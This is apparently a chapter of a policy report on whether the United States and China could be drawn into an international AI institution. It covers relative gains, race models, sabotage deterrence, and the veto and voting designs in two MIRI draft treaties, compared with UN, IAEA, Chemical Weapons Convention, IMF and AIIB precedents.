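The participation condition assumes that Washington does not mind how much Beijing gets, provided that Washington gets enough. In the 1980s Joseph Grieco and other realist scholars of international relations argued that states care about *relative gains*, meaning how much better one state does than another. They thought a government may refuse a deal that makes it richer if the deal enriches its rival more, because the rival could use the difference against it later. Their opponents, including Robert Keohane, thought that states mostly care about their own *absolute gains* and that institutions can help them cooperate.

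A small concern for relative gains is enough to break the illustrative deal. If each government subtracts a quarter of its rival's share from the value of its own, and both put the risk of racing at 25 per cent, the minimum shares rise from 0.61 and 0.31 to about 0.66 and 0.35, which together slightly exceed 1. If each counted a rival's gain as equal to its own loss, it would see a catastrophe that ruined both countries as leaving neither ahead, so no reduction in risk could produce a deal that made both better off.

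Robert Powell proposed a way to resolve this dispute in 1991. In his model, states care about relative gains when war would do the attacker so little harm that a state could use an advantage gained now to conquer another later. When force is no longer a realistic option, cooperation becomes possible again. Much of AI's value has little to do with military advantage. A cure discovered in Shanghai does little to threaten the United States, whereas a model that can find flaws in an opponent's networks has immediate military use. An institution that divided medical and economic benefits while limiting the most dangerous capabilities would give both governments less reason to worry about relative gains, though the same model often provides both the benefits and the dangerous capabilities.

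The number of states also affects whether joining is worthwhile. In a group of many equals, a state that falls a little behind one partner may still move ahead of several others. The United States and China mainly compare themselves with each other, so moving ahead of other states would do little to make up for falling behind.

### What race models add

The models so far take the risk of racing as given, but in practice the racers create it by skipping precautions. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) centres on that choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins the race. Its AI works as intended with a probability equal to its level of safety, and otherwise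 causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In this model, greater enmity always raises the risk of disaster, and more competitors usually raise it too. A high μ lowers that risk because a team then gains little by cutting corners on safety.

Surprisingly, the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities or their own. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and μ of 2, the formulas give no chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability. The chance rises to 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42 per cent if each knows everyone's. A leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. The risk is never higher when nobody knows any capability than in the other two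 cases, but public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and cutting corners on safety gives a large advantage. With enmity and μ both at 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent if teams know only their own capability and 67 per cent if all capabilities are public.

This warning applies to information that arrives without any limit on the race, because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot make an agreement. It therefore need not contradict Fearon, who argues that secrets prevent a deal. An institution could reduce the risk from such information by having inspectors confirm that nobody has exceeded a training limit, without publishing how good each country's models are. If the institution then collapsed, neither government would have learned exactly how close its rival was.

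A newer paper, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), applies this kind of reasoning to a pause on superintelligence. Roussel, Lauwaert and their colleagues are mostly philosophers, and two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence before it is safe. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause to maximise safety. Racing brings a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the racer wins. The outcome depends on the gap between the two states, the winner's advantage, the uncertainty about who would win, and how bad losing control would be compared with the value of a safe victory.

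The model produces four situations. If a catastrophe would do enough harm, each state pauses whatever the other does. If it would do little harm, both race. In between, both would prefer to pause together, but each fears being the only one to pause. When one state is well ahead, the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up.

For two equally matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty, the formulas imply that each would pause alongside its rival once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Each would pause while its rival raced only if a catastrophe were almost 9 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between these two thresholds, each government could sincerely want a joint pause and still keep racing until it had good evidence that the other had stopped.

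A gap between the states changes what each would demand. If one leads by enough to win 73 per cent of the time when both behave alike, the leader would join a pause at a cost of 0.4, while the laggard would need 2.8. In the illustration with shares, by contrast, the more confident state was harder to satisfy. The models differ because Roussel and colleagues let the leader keep its advantage during a joint pause, whereas the shares in the participation condition are open to negotiation. An agreement that froze both countries' positions would suit the United States fairly well but China badly, so China would want something in return. If the agreement let China catch up, the United States would want something instead.

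How much special terms can achieve also depends on the strategic situation between the two governments. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe the race as a *trust dilemma*, in which either mutual restraint or a mutual race can be stable, depending on what each side expects the other to do. They doubt that any realistic promise or payment could change what states prefer when their survival is at stake. If they are right, reassurance matters much more than a generous share, and the most useful special term is the one that lets each power see what the other is doing.

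Fearon was sceptical of such explanations in the case of war. He thought that two states that both preferred restraint should be able to agree on it by talking, so if they failed, there must be some other cause. His objection is somewhat persuasive here. American and Chinese officials now talk regularly about AI, but neither government has proposed a joint pause, so at least one of them probably still prefers the race.

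### The threat of sabotage

Joining an institution becomes more attractive if its designers improve the terms or if a rival makes staying out worse. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that rivals are already doing the second. They expect that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it saw the rival nearing dominance through AI, first with covert cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

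In the participation condition, a credible threat of sabotage reduces what a state expects to keep from racing. When both governments put the risk of racing at 10 per cent, their minimum shares add up to 1.10 and no deal exists. If each also expected sabotage to destroy a tenth of its winnings, the sum would fall to 0.99 and a deal would become just possible. If one state were easier to sabotage than the other, it would have to accept a smaller share, and so would have a strong reason to protect its laboratories before negotiating.

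*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that such threats are practical because the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. A rival only has to disrupt the project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack.

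The main reply is that the threat of sabotage may give a state no reason to stop. Iskander Rehman of the research institute RAND and his colleagues argue that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can still push a state away from the riskiest methods, especially letting AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. A state that ignored the threats would also have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research.

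Rehman's objection is strongest when the threatened state gets nothing for stopping. If an institution offered it a share of the benefits, the state would get *s* instead of zero for giving up the race. Sabotage and special terms could therefore work better together than either does alone, though a government might not trust an offer that came with a threat to its data centres.

Other critics, including AI Frontiers in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubt that states could see enough to make the threat work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* accepts the basic picture of the rivalry but argues that the red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor. Wildeford adds in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that an attacked state might not know who was responsible and that the attacker could not be sure of success.

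Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can tolerate some ambiguity, as it does with cyberattacks on power grids, and that attribution matters little when the aim is to stop a project. They also see inspection as the way to make red lines more precise. But a government that cannot tell an ordinary training run from a bid for dominance may attack too early, and fear of such an attack may push its rival to hurry. Sabotage would then lower the value of staying out partly by raising r_race, the danger that an institution is supposed to reduce.

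### How the two governments judge the race

Neither government has published an estimate of *w* or *r*, so their views must be inferred from what leaders say and do. In public, Trump treats the danger as small. He told Asian and Pacific leaders in November that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that governments should watch, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026). Two months earlier, he had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) also quotes his remark that the Justice Department was America's guardrail.

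His administration has been less relaxed than he sounds, since Bessent says the American side proposed the incident channel. But its first concern is still to keep the American lead. AsiaOne reported that after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks. He also thought China was probably many years behind in chips. That gap is much larger than the six to eight months between the two countries' models, and a government that believes in it may expect the American lead in AI to grow.

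Xi gives more weight to the danger in his public remarks. Beside Trump in September, he said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Roytburg. He repeated the appeal in Shenzhen. China also regulates AI more at home. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Matt Sheehan, 2026) calls China's rules the most extensive and detailed in the world, with mandatory registration and testing of models. But the early rules served mainly to control information, so they are weak evidence that Beijing fears losing control of a superintelligence.

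Beijing's view of the lead is harder to judge. Xi's wish for looser chip controls suggests that he sees American hardware as an advantage. But Bessent complained that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia chips that Washington allows them to buy, because they were building their own. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has also announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Spending on that scale suggests that China does not think it has lost the race, although Alibaba's plans are not the government's.

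Some observers think fear of disaster is already bringing the United States and China together. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an essay republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds that many countries share four worries: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape human control. A Chinese framework for advanced AI and a draft bill in the US Congress both single out models trained with around 10²⁶ FLOP. Bessent said in May that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

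Roussel and colleagues also think that leaders increasingly fear a loss of control. They cite warnings from leading scientists, polls in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI threatened humanity, and the testing institutes that governments founded after the Bletchley summit. But most of the government action they list dates from 2023 and 2024, and Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety when he returned to office. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI (2026)* similarly infers a shared belief in the danger from a 2023 statement on extinction that prominent American and Chinese AI figures signed. But neither country's president signed the statement, which shows only what its signatories believed.

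The four shared worries also differ in how much cooperation they require. Each government can do a good deal about terrorists by testing and securing models made in its own country. A race that ends in loss of control most requires joint limits, and the GCSP essay calls it the most debated of the four. Agreement on the other three can support a hotline or common tests without making either government willing to slow down.

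The opposite view is that each government expects to do well enough from racing and distrusts the other's reasons for wanting limits. American officials can see a Chinese proposal for restraint as an attempt to gain time, and China's partners are suspicious of American motives in turn. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Sheehan thinks that leaders in each capital will assume the other side is taking no precautions if they have no information about them. That assumption can raise a government's estimate of the risk, but it also makes the other side's promise to join look worthless.

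Sheehan thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. He prefers "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer for its own reasons and the two exchange testing methods and warnings. He also opposes trading looser chip controls for Chinese safety measures, because a government that adopts safety rules only as a concession will apply them half-heartedly. This is a serious objection to using special terms to secure participation. Parallel safety could even make an institution harder to found, since a lower risk of racing raises the minimum shares. If it cut the risk from 25 to 10 per cent in the illustration, no deal would be possible, although both countries would be much safer.

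The public record most resembles the case in which only China thinks racing is dangerous and no deal exists. Xi may be exaggerating his concern, since a country behind in the race gains from any rule that slows the leader. Trump may be more worried than he admits, and an accident could change his mind quickly. But for now, a larger share would probably not be enough to persuade the United States to join. The American government would first have to believe that racing is more dangerous, or its lead less secure, than its leaders say in public.

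## Reserved seats and vetoes

An institution can reassure a powerful state by giving it a reserved seat on the governing council that the state keeps without having to win elections. The seat gives the state information and a voice in debates, but the other members can still outvote it unless it also has a veto. Two draft treaties from 2025 are a good test of how much the veto matters, because they place nearly the same limits on AI and differ mainly in who decides. Both have ties to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, California, that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe.

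### Two designs for a council

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared in September 2025 on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) revised the draft in November. Under either version, states would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and international staff would monitor runs above 10²². The ban would cover a model like DeepSeek's R1, which took about four times the permitted amount to train.

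The September draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency. All members meet in a conference with one vote each, and a council of fifteen takes the urgent decisions. Five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France), and the conference elects the other ten for two-year terms. These numbers and terms match the Security Council's, but nobody has a veto, and most decisions need only a majority. The five permanent members could not block a decision on their own, even one that needs two thirds, because the ten elected members make up exactly that share. The five also could not prevent a meeting by staying away, since ten members are enough for a quorum.

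In the November draft, the council consists of the United States and China. It acts only when both agree, and each can veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the expert staff that tracks chips and monitors training. The two may invite other states to join their debates, but not to vote. They alone pay the regular budget and amend the treaty. Other members may suggest amendments, which the council may ignore.

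The earlier design drew mainly on historical precedent. In a talk about a still earlier version, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) modelled its agency on the IAEA and argued that governments had done similar things before in nuclear and chemical arms control. Scher and colleagues give other reasons for the two-member council. They want power over the agreement to reflect "the underlying geopolitical realities", since no agreement can work unless it serves the strategic interests of both countries. They also think that a small council can change the rules faster, and that the technical staff can act quickly if vetoes come after their decisions rather than before. They expect the consensus rule to protect the limits from short-term pressure to relax them.

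Scher and colleagues left the council's final membership to negotiation and expected other states with leverage over AI to join it. Six months later, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) described the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" American and Chinese, which implies that other states might never join.

The November draft's claim to precedent is weak. Scher and colleagues say that their council emulates the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors, but that board has 35 members and usually decides by majority. A closer precedent is the joint commission that the United States and the Soviet Union set up under the START treaty on nuclear arms, which could act only when both sides agreed.

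### An emergency change to the training limit

Suppose the technical staff discover a method that makes a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP as dangerous as a much larger one used to be. Under both drafts, the director-general can lower the limit at once if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

The September council first looks for consensus. If it finds none within 24 hours, it decides by a majority of those present and voting. The United States and China could both oppose the lower limit and lose by thirteen votes to two. Their companies would then have to obey a rule that neither government wanted, written mostly by states with no frontier developers. The procedure is quick and hard to block, but the risk of being outvoted gives both governments a reason to stay out, which special terms are meant to remove.

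The November draft's emergency clause allows the lower limit for thirty days. After that, the old limit returns unless Washington and Beijing both approve the change. Either might be able to restore the old limit sooner, because the veto clause lets each of them veto the technical body's decisions and makes no exception for emergencies.

The same veto also prevents either power from loosening the limit alone, which is the stability that Scher and colleagues want. But a training run of a given size becomes more dangerous as methods improve, so deadlock favours whichever government worries less about the risk. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years of deadlock at that rate, developers could do with 10²⁴ FLOP what had once taken nine times as much. The draft also restricts the research behind this progress,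 which should slow it, but the emergency power exists for cases in which those restrictions fail.

Each power has a second veto because the two-member council must adopt the budget by consensus. Either government could therefore withhold money from the technical staff without opposing any safety measure. The council must also choose the director-general by consensus, so either power could leave the post empty when the four-year term ended, though neither could dismiss an incumbent alone. The September draft avoids most of this, because the conference adopts the budget and two thirds of the council can appoint or recall the director-general.

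### An inspection of an American or Chinese site

Suppose American intelligence finds signs of an unregistered data centre in western China. Under both drafts, the United States may request a challenge inspection, and China must admit the inspectors within 24 hours if the council votes for the inspection.

In the September draft, Article X requires a majority of the council, or eight votes. China may vote on its own case, but its vote alone cannot stop the inspection. It could still delay the inspection, because the inspected state must approve the members of the inspection team. The agency must keep lists of approved inspectors, and if China had already accepted enough names, it would have little room to object. If it had not, it could reject one inspector after another while trucks left the site, although officials may search vehicles during the wait.

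Article X of the November draft requires "consensus of the Executive Council". The council's two members are the United States and China, and the article does not exclude a member from a decision about itself. Each can therefore block an inspection of its own sites or of sites in a friendly third country. Article XI, on disputes, has the same weakness, because the council has to determine that a member broke the agreement, and the accused member would have to agree.

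Scher and colleagues do not rely on the council alone. Declared data centres would be under continuous monitoring, which would not require a new vote. Each power would also run its own intelligence effort, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. The veto therefore matters most for hidden sites, but challenge inspections exist for exactly those sites. If China turned inspectors away from a building that satellites had identified as a probable data centre, the refusal itself would give American officials reason to suspect a violation.

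Other members could then act without the council. Article XII lets any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware, though normally only after milder measures such as sanctions. The council reviews the action only afterwards, and a finding against the United States or China would again need that country's consent. China could therefore veto an inspection of one of its data centres, and the treaty could still allow other members to attack it. This would be a poor substitute for an inspection, and close to the standoff over sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe.

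| | September draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Five reserved seats and ten elected ones | The United States and China, with room for others |
| Emergency change after thirty days | Continues if a majority of those voting approve | Continues only if both powers approve |
| Challenge inspection | Needs eight of fifteen votes | Needs both powers |
| Can an accused power block the inspection? | Not by voting, but it must approve the inspectors | Yes |
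| Amendments to the treaty | Any member state can block them | Only the council's members can block them |

Even the September draft leaves the United States and China some veto power. Its council can find a violation and call for sanctions by majority vote. According to the notes at If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the council may also take its recommendations to the UN Security Council, following the model of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Either country could veto any binding action there.

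### What the veto bought in 1945

The founders of the United Nations treated the veto as a condition of great-power membership. Franklin Roosevelt, Winston Churchill and Joseph Stalin agreed on the voting formula at Yalta in February 1945, and it became Article 27 of the UN Charter. Procedural decisions needed any seven votes on the eleven-member Security Council. All other decisions needed seven votes including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". A state involved in a dispute had to abstain when the council recommended a peaceful settlement, but not when the council considered sanctions or force, so a permanent member could always veto their use against itself.

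Smaller states fought the veto at the San Francisco conference in 1945. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China argued in a joint statement that the permanent members could not be expected to act on so serious a matter as peace because of a decision "in which they had not concurred". Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, tore up a copy of the draft Charter to show the conference that defeating the veto would mean destroying the Charter. Australia's proposal to remove the veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. Delegates then accepted the whole voting formula by 30 votes to 2, again with 15 abstentions.

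The American Senate approved the UN Charter in July 1945 by 89 votes to 2. It had twice refused to let the United States join the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, even though the League's council generally needed unanimity, which would have given the United States a veto too. The veto was probably necessary for American membership in 1945 but not enough on its own. The war had also changed what Americans expected to happen if they stayed out.

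A veto gives its holder a reason to keep attending. In January 1950 the Soviet Union began boycotting the Security Council over who should represent China. In its absence, the council recommended that UN members send forces to defend South Korea, which the Soviet Union could have vetoed had it been present. The Soviet delegate returned in August. None of the five permanent members has ever left the United Nations.

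The UN Security Council's special terms for five states turned out to be permanent. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) notes that the same five have held the permanent seats since 1945, although the UN has grown from 51 members to 193, and that the council has expanded only once, in 1965. The five can also veto any amendment to the Charter, including one that would take away their vetoes. A two-member AI council that controls its own enlargement would have the same defect from the start.

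### The Baruch Plan

The United States tried the opposite approach with nuclear energy in 1946. The UN General Assembly's first resolution had created an Atomic Energy Commission to find a system of control, and the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the commission on 14 June. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear production, starting with uranium mines, and would inspect the rest. Baruch also demanded, as earlier American drafts had not, that states that broke the rules face punishment, with "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

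Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later. He proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, and he rejected any weakening of the great powers' veto. In December, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov conceded that the veto should not apply to the daily work of an inspection body, but he wanted to keep it for the Security Council's decisions on punishment.

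Baruch insisted on a vote anyway. At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members supported his plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. In June 1948, nine members of the Security Council voted to approve the commission's proposals and two voted against, but the Soviet vote was a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb fourteen months later. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the IAEA's board, describes the commission's work as almost fruitless debate over how much inspectors could see and measure. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

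The veto clause was only one obstacle to agreement on the Baruch Plan. Even with the Soviet veto preserved, the plan would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union gave up a programme it was rushing to complete. The American official Dean Acheson, whose committee had done the groundwork for the plan, thought that Baruch's demand for sure punishment added nothing and was almost certain to prevent Soviet agreement. Punishing a great power would have required a war, whatever the treaty provided.

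Acheson's point suggests a bargain for AI in which the United States and China keep a veto over punishment but not over inspection. The veto over punishment would barely weaken the institution, because no council could force either country to accept a penalty anyway. Letting them block inspections would do much more harm, because inspectors can produce facts that neither government could get alone. Molotov's concession separated punishment from inspection in roughly the same way, though nobody ever tested how far he meant it.

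### Seats without a veto at the IAEA

The IAEA has kept its most powerful members for almost seventy years without giving them a veto. Its Statute sets a rule for filling the reserved board seats instead of naming the states that hold them. Mayhew traces the original rule to talks among twelve governments in 1956. Under it, the outgoing board each year designated the five members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" and the most advanced member in each region that the five did not cover. The first five were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. The first board had 23 members, ten of them elected by the full membership.

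Many governments objected even to this. Israel complained that no major organisation chose its governing body in so "tortuous" a way. India's delegate feared that a few industrial countries would dominate the board and create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. Egypt wanted countries that claimed superiority in atomic energy to prove it. An AI institution could ask for similar proof of superiority in AI, and figures on compute would supply at least some of it.

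A seat that depends on capability, unlike one reserved for a named country, can pass to another state if the technology moves. The Institute for Security Studies' *Civil society unveils detailed proposals on UNSC reform* applies this idea to the Security Council, with seats for global powers that meet three minimum criteria and no veto for any of them. But such a rule can change only who holds a seat, not the number of seats. The IAEA's members needed an amendment, adopted in 1984 and in force from 1990, to make room for China.

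Without a veto, the leading states do lose votes on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 1961 the Soviet Union complained that the Western powers and their allies had an "automatic voting majority" there. It proposed dividing the seats equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries. The proposal failed, but the Soviet Union stayed in the agency. In June 2025 Russia and China voted against finding Iran in breach of its obligations, but the board approved the finding by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions.

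Two features of the nuclear system made it easier for great powers to accept a seat without a veto, so this precedent is weaker evidence than it looks that they would accept one elsewhere. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to place their weapons programmes under inspection, so the board mostly judges other states. And if the board reports a violation, any binding sanctions have to come from the Security Council, where each of the five has a veto. An AI agency would have to spend most of its time on the United States and China, so both would have to expect the board's majority to judge their own conduct.

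### Does a veto leave a power unbound?

Critics of the veto argue that it brings a powerful state into an institution by exempting that state from the institution's authority. On 25 February 2022, a day after invading Ukraine, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution deploring the attack. Eleven members had voted for the resolution and three had abstained. If the United States and China held vetoes on an AI council, either could similarly block action against a forbidden training run by one of its own laboratories.

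But a veto blocks only decisions the council has yet to make. Under the November draft, neither power could veto the ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP or the duty to register large chip clusters, which would bind both from the first day. Each could still block proof that it had broken these rules. The more a treaty settles in its text, the less damage a veto does, though it is unwise to settle everything in advance when the technology is changing fast.

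There is also some evidence that states comply more when they cannot be outvoted. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note, draws on a study of about 300 organisations and finds that those dealing with security are more likely to require unanimity. It associates unanimity with easy recruitment and high compliance, but also with slow decisions. These patterns do not show that unanimity causes compliance. States may demand unanimity for promises they already intend to keep, and many of the security bodies are alliances whose members trust each other far more than the United States trusts China.

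Giving the United States and China a veto over inspections could defeat its own purpose. Each could keep foreign inspectors out of its own sites, but neither could be sure of inspecting the other's. Cheating would be easier, which could rule out any deal, as it did for the weak institution in the earlier illustration. The United States would lose more than China, because it has little to gain from joining besides the assurance that it can inspect Chinese sites.

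Replacing the two-power design with a universal one would not necessarily help. According to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a project led by a smaller group of countries would probably suffer less from stalemate in the Security Council than one led by the UN, but would also be less likely to include China.

### Narrower vetoes

One remedy is to limit the veto to subjects on which a government could not reasonably give way. The United States and China might each keep a veto over amendments, the admission of new council members and any relaxation of the training limits, but not over inspections or findings of fact. Each could then refuse new obligations but could not use its veto to hide a breach of existing ones.

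The treaty would have to list these subjects precisely. In 1945 the great powers agreed that the veto in the UN Security Council should not apply to procedural questions, but they also claimed a veto over whether a question was procedural. A permanent member could therefore block a proposal from being treated as procedural, and then veto the proposal itself. A vague exemption for "national security" in an AI treaty would allow a similar tactic, because almost any large data centre can have a military use.

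Reformers have also proposed making a veto harder to use. The Quincy Institute (2024) suggests that a permanent member's veto on the Security Council should stand only if at least one other member also votes no. Under such a rule, on the September draft's fifteen-member council, the United States could block a decision with British support, or China with Russian support, but neither could do so alone. The rule would not work on a council of two, where the only other member is the rival. Governments at the UN still disagree widely on such ideas. Amani Africa's *Recent developments and current state of the Inter-Governmental Negotiation* lists proposals that range from giving new permanent members a veto to limiting its use by current ones.

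Automatic inspections have a stronger precedent. Both MIRI drafts cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as the model for their challenge inspections, but they reverse its voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote within twelve hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. The council has 41 members, so an accused government needs 31 others to vote to stop the inspection. A state also cannot object to the inspectors on the team once it has received notice of the inspection. Adopting that rule would close the gap in the September draft.

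The United States, China and Russia all joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so great powers can accept, at least on paper, a rule that denies them a veto over inspections. The rule has not really been tested, because no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years. The American law that puts the convention into effect also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, which restores something like the veto the United States gave up by joining. Such a refusal would still break the treaty, so it would have more serious consequences for the United States than a lawful veto in a council. But AI laboratories hold secrets worth far more than those of most chemical plants, and presidents would be tempted to refuse inspections despite those consequences.

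A third approach is to change what happens when the two powers disagree. Under the November draft, an emergency limit disappears unless both approve it. The treaty could instead keep the limit in force unless both agreed to lift it, so that either could preserve it with a veto. The Security Council used a rule of this kind in its 2015 resolution on the Iran nuclear deal. If a party to the deal complained that Iran had seriously broken it, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four votes in September, and the sanctions returned that month. Russia and China, which had voted for the resolution, refused to recognise the result.

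A country can also get round such a rule by blocking appointments, as happened at the World Trade Organization. Since 1995 its members have had to accept a ruling in a trade dispute unless all of them, the winner included, agree to reject it. But the appointment of appeal judges still requires consensus, and the United States blocked new appointments until the appeals body stopped working in December 2019. A losing government can now stall a ruling by appealing, because there are no judges to hear the appeal. Under the November draft, the appointment of a director-general and the budget could be blocked in the same way. A treaty could keep the old budget and the sitting director-general in place until both powers agreed on a change.

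Emergency limits that last until both powers lift them would worry whichever government expected to gain more from training. A director-general might lower the limit on weak evidence, and the rival could then keep it low for strategic reasons. The United States, as the leader, has more reason to fear this today, though China would have as much reason if a low limit stopped it from catching up. Both would be more likely to accept the rule if the director-general could cut the limit by no more than half and had to present new evidence to both powers each year to keep the cut in force.

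## Votes weighted by money or capability

A treaty can also protect a powerful state without naming it, by weighting votes so that the state has enough to block a supermajority. Smaller states may find this easier to accept than a written veto, because in principle any country that contributes enough could gain the same power. But the founders usually know which country will have it when they choose the supermajority threshold.

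### The IMF and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, distributes votes mainly by *quota*, the sum that each member commits to it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025), the United States holds 16.49 per cent of the votes, and major policy decisions need 85 per cent. The United States can therefore block these decisions even if the other 190 members all vote in favour. Approving a loan takes only half of the votes, so the other members can do it without US support.

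American governments have guarded this narrow margin. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) explains that the United States let its share fall over the years, which made room for new members and reduced its costs, but protected its veto. In 1978, when the American share was close to 20 per cent, the members raised the majority needed to amend the fund's treaty from 80 to 85 per cent.

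A dispute over quotas shows how such a veto works today. In December 2023 the fund's governors approved an increase, which takes effect only if members holding 85 per cent of the quotas consent. By late October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 per cent had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent under the 16th GRQ* (2025), but the US Congress had not approved the increase. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) moved the deadline again, to 15 November 2026. The increase would leave the American veto intact, and both Biden and Trump asked Congress to approve it. The journalists Lawder and Shalal reported in April that some Republicans nevertheless thought it favoured China, because the members had also agreed to revise the quotas later and give large emerging economies more influence.

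China has reason to want that revision. Its share of world output rose from 3.6 per cent in 2000 to 17.7 per cent in 2024, but it still has only about 6 per cent of the IMF's votes. The Congressional Research Service notes that many observers see this gap as one of China's motives for founding the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which opened in Beijing in 2016. Letting the strongest member block changes to vote weights may therefore keep that member in the institution but push a rising member to found another.

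China copied the American arrangement in its own bank, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB). The most important decisions need the support of two thirds of the governors, one from each member, who must together hold three quarters of all votes. China held 26.4 per cent of the votes in May 2026, so it can block these decisions alone. It started with 26.06 per cent, according to the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, and has stayed just above the 25 per cent it needs. These decisions include suspending a member that fails to meet its obligations, according to an AIIB securities filing, so China can prevent its own suspension.

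China had to provide about 30 per cent of the bank's capital to get 26 per cent of the votes, and with them a blocking share, because some votes don't depend on capital. Every member gets some basic votes and the founders get a few more, and Natalie Lichtenstein, the bank's first general counsel, calculates that money determines less than 90 per cent of the voting power. Small members are also protected because major decisions need the support of two thirds of the governors. AIIB (2026) lists 111 approved members, so any 38 of them could block such a decision, however little they had paid. Neither the United States nor Japan is on the list, so the bank shows that Beijing wants a blocking share in an institution it leads, but not whether it would let a rival have one too.

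A high threshold also weakens the member it protects. Political scientists measure voting power with the Banzhaf index, which counts how often a member's vote would turn a losing coalition into a winning one. Suppose one member has 40 votes and three others have 20 each. If decisions need a simple majority, the large member has half of all these decisive votes. If they need 85 per cent, all four must agree, so each has a quarter of the power and the large member's extra votes give it no advantage. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites the economist Dennis Leech's finding that the United States has much more power at the IMF than its share of votes suggests, but that this power falls steeply as the required majority rises. At 85 per cent, the United States can block almost any decision but needs nearly every other member's support to pass one.

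### How ITER divides its votes

The United States and China have also accepted votes weighted by contribution in a technical project, the experimental fusion reactor ITER in southern France. According to Forethought, Europe, the host, has 45.6 per cent of the votes, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States have 9.1 per cent each, so the United States and China together have less than half of Europe's share.

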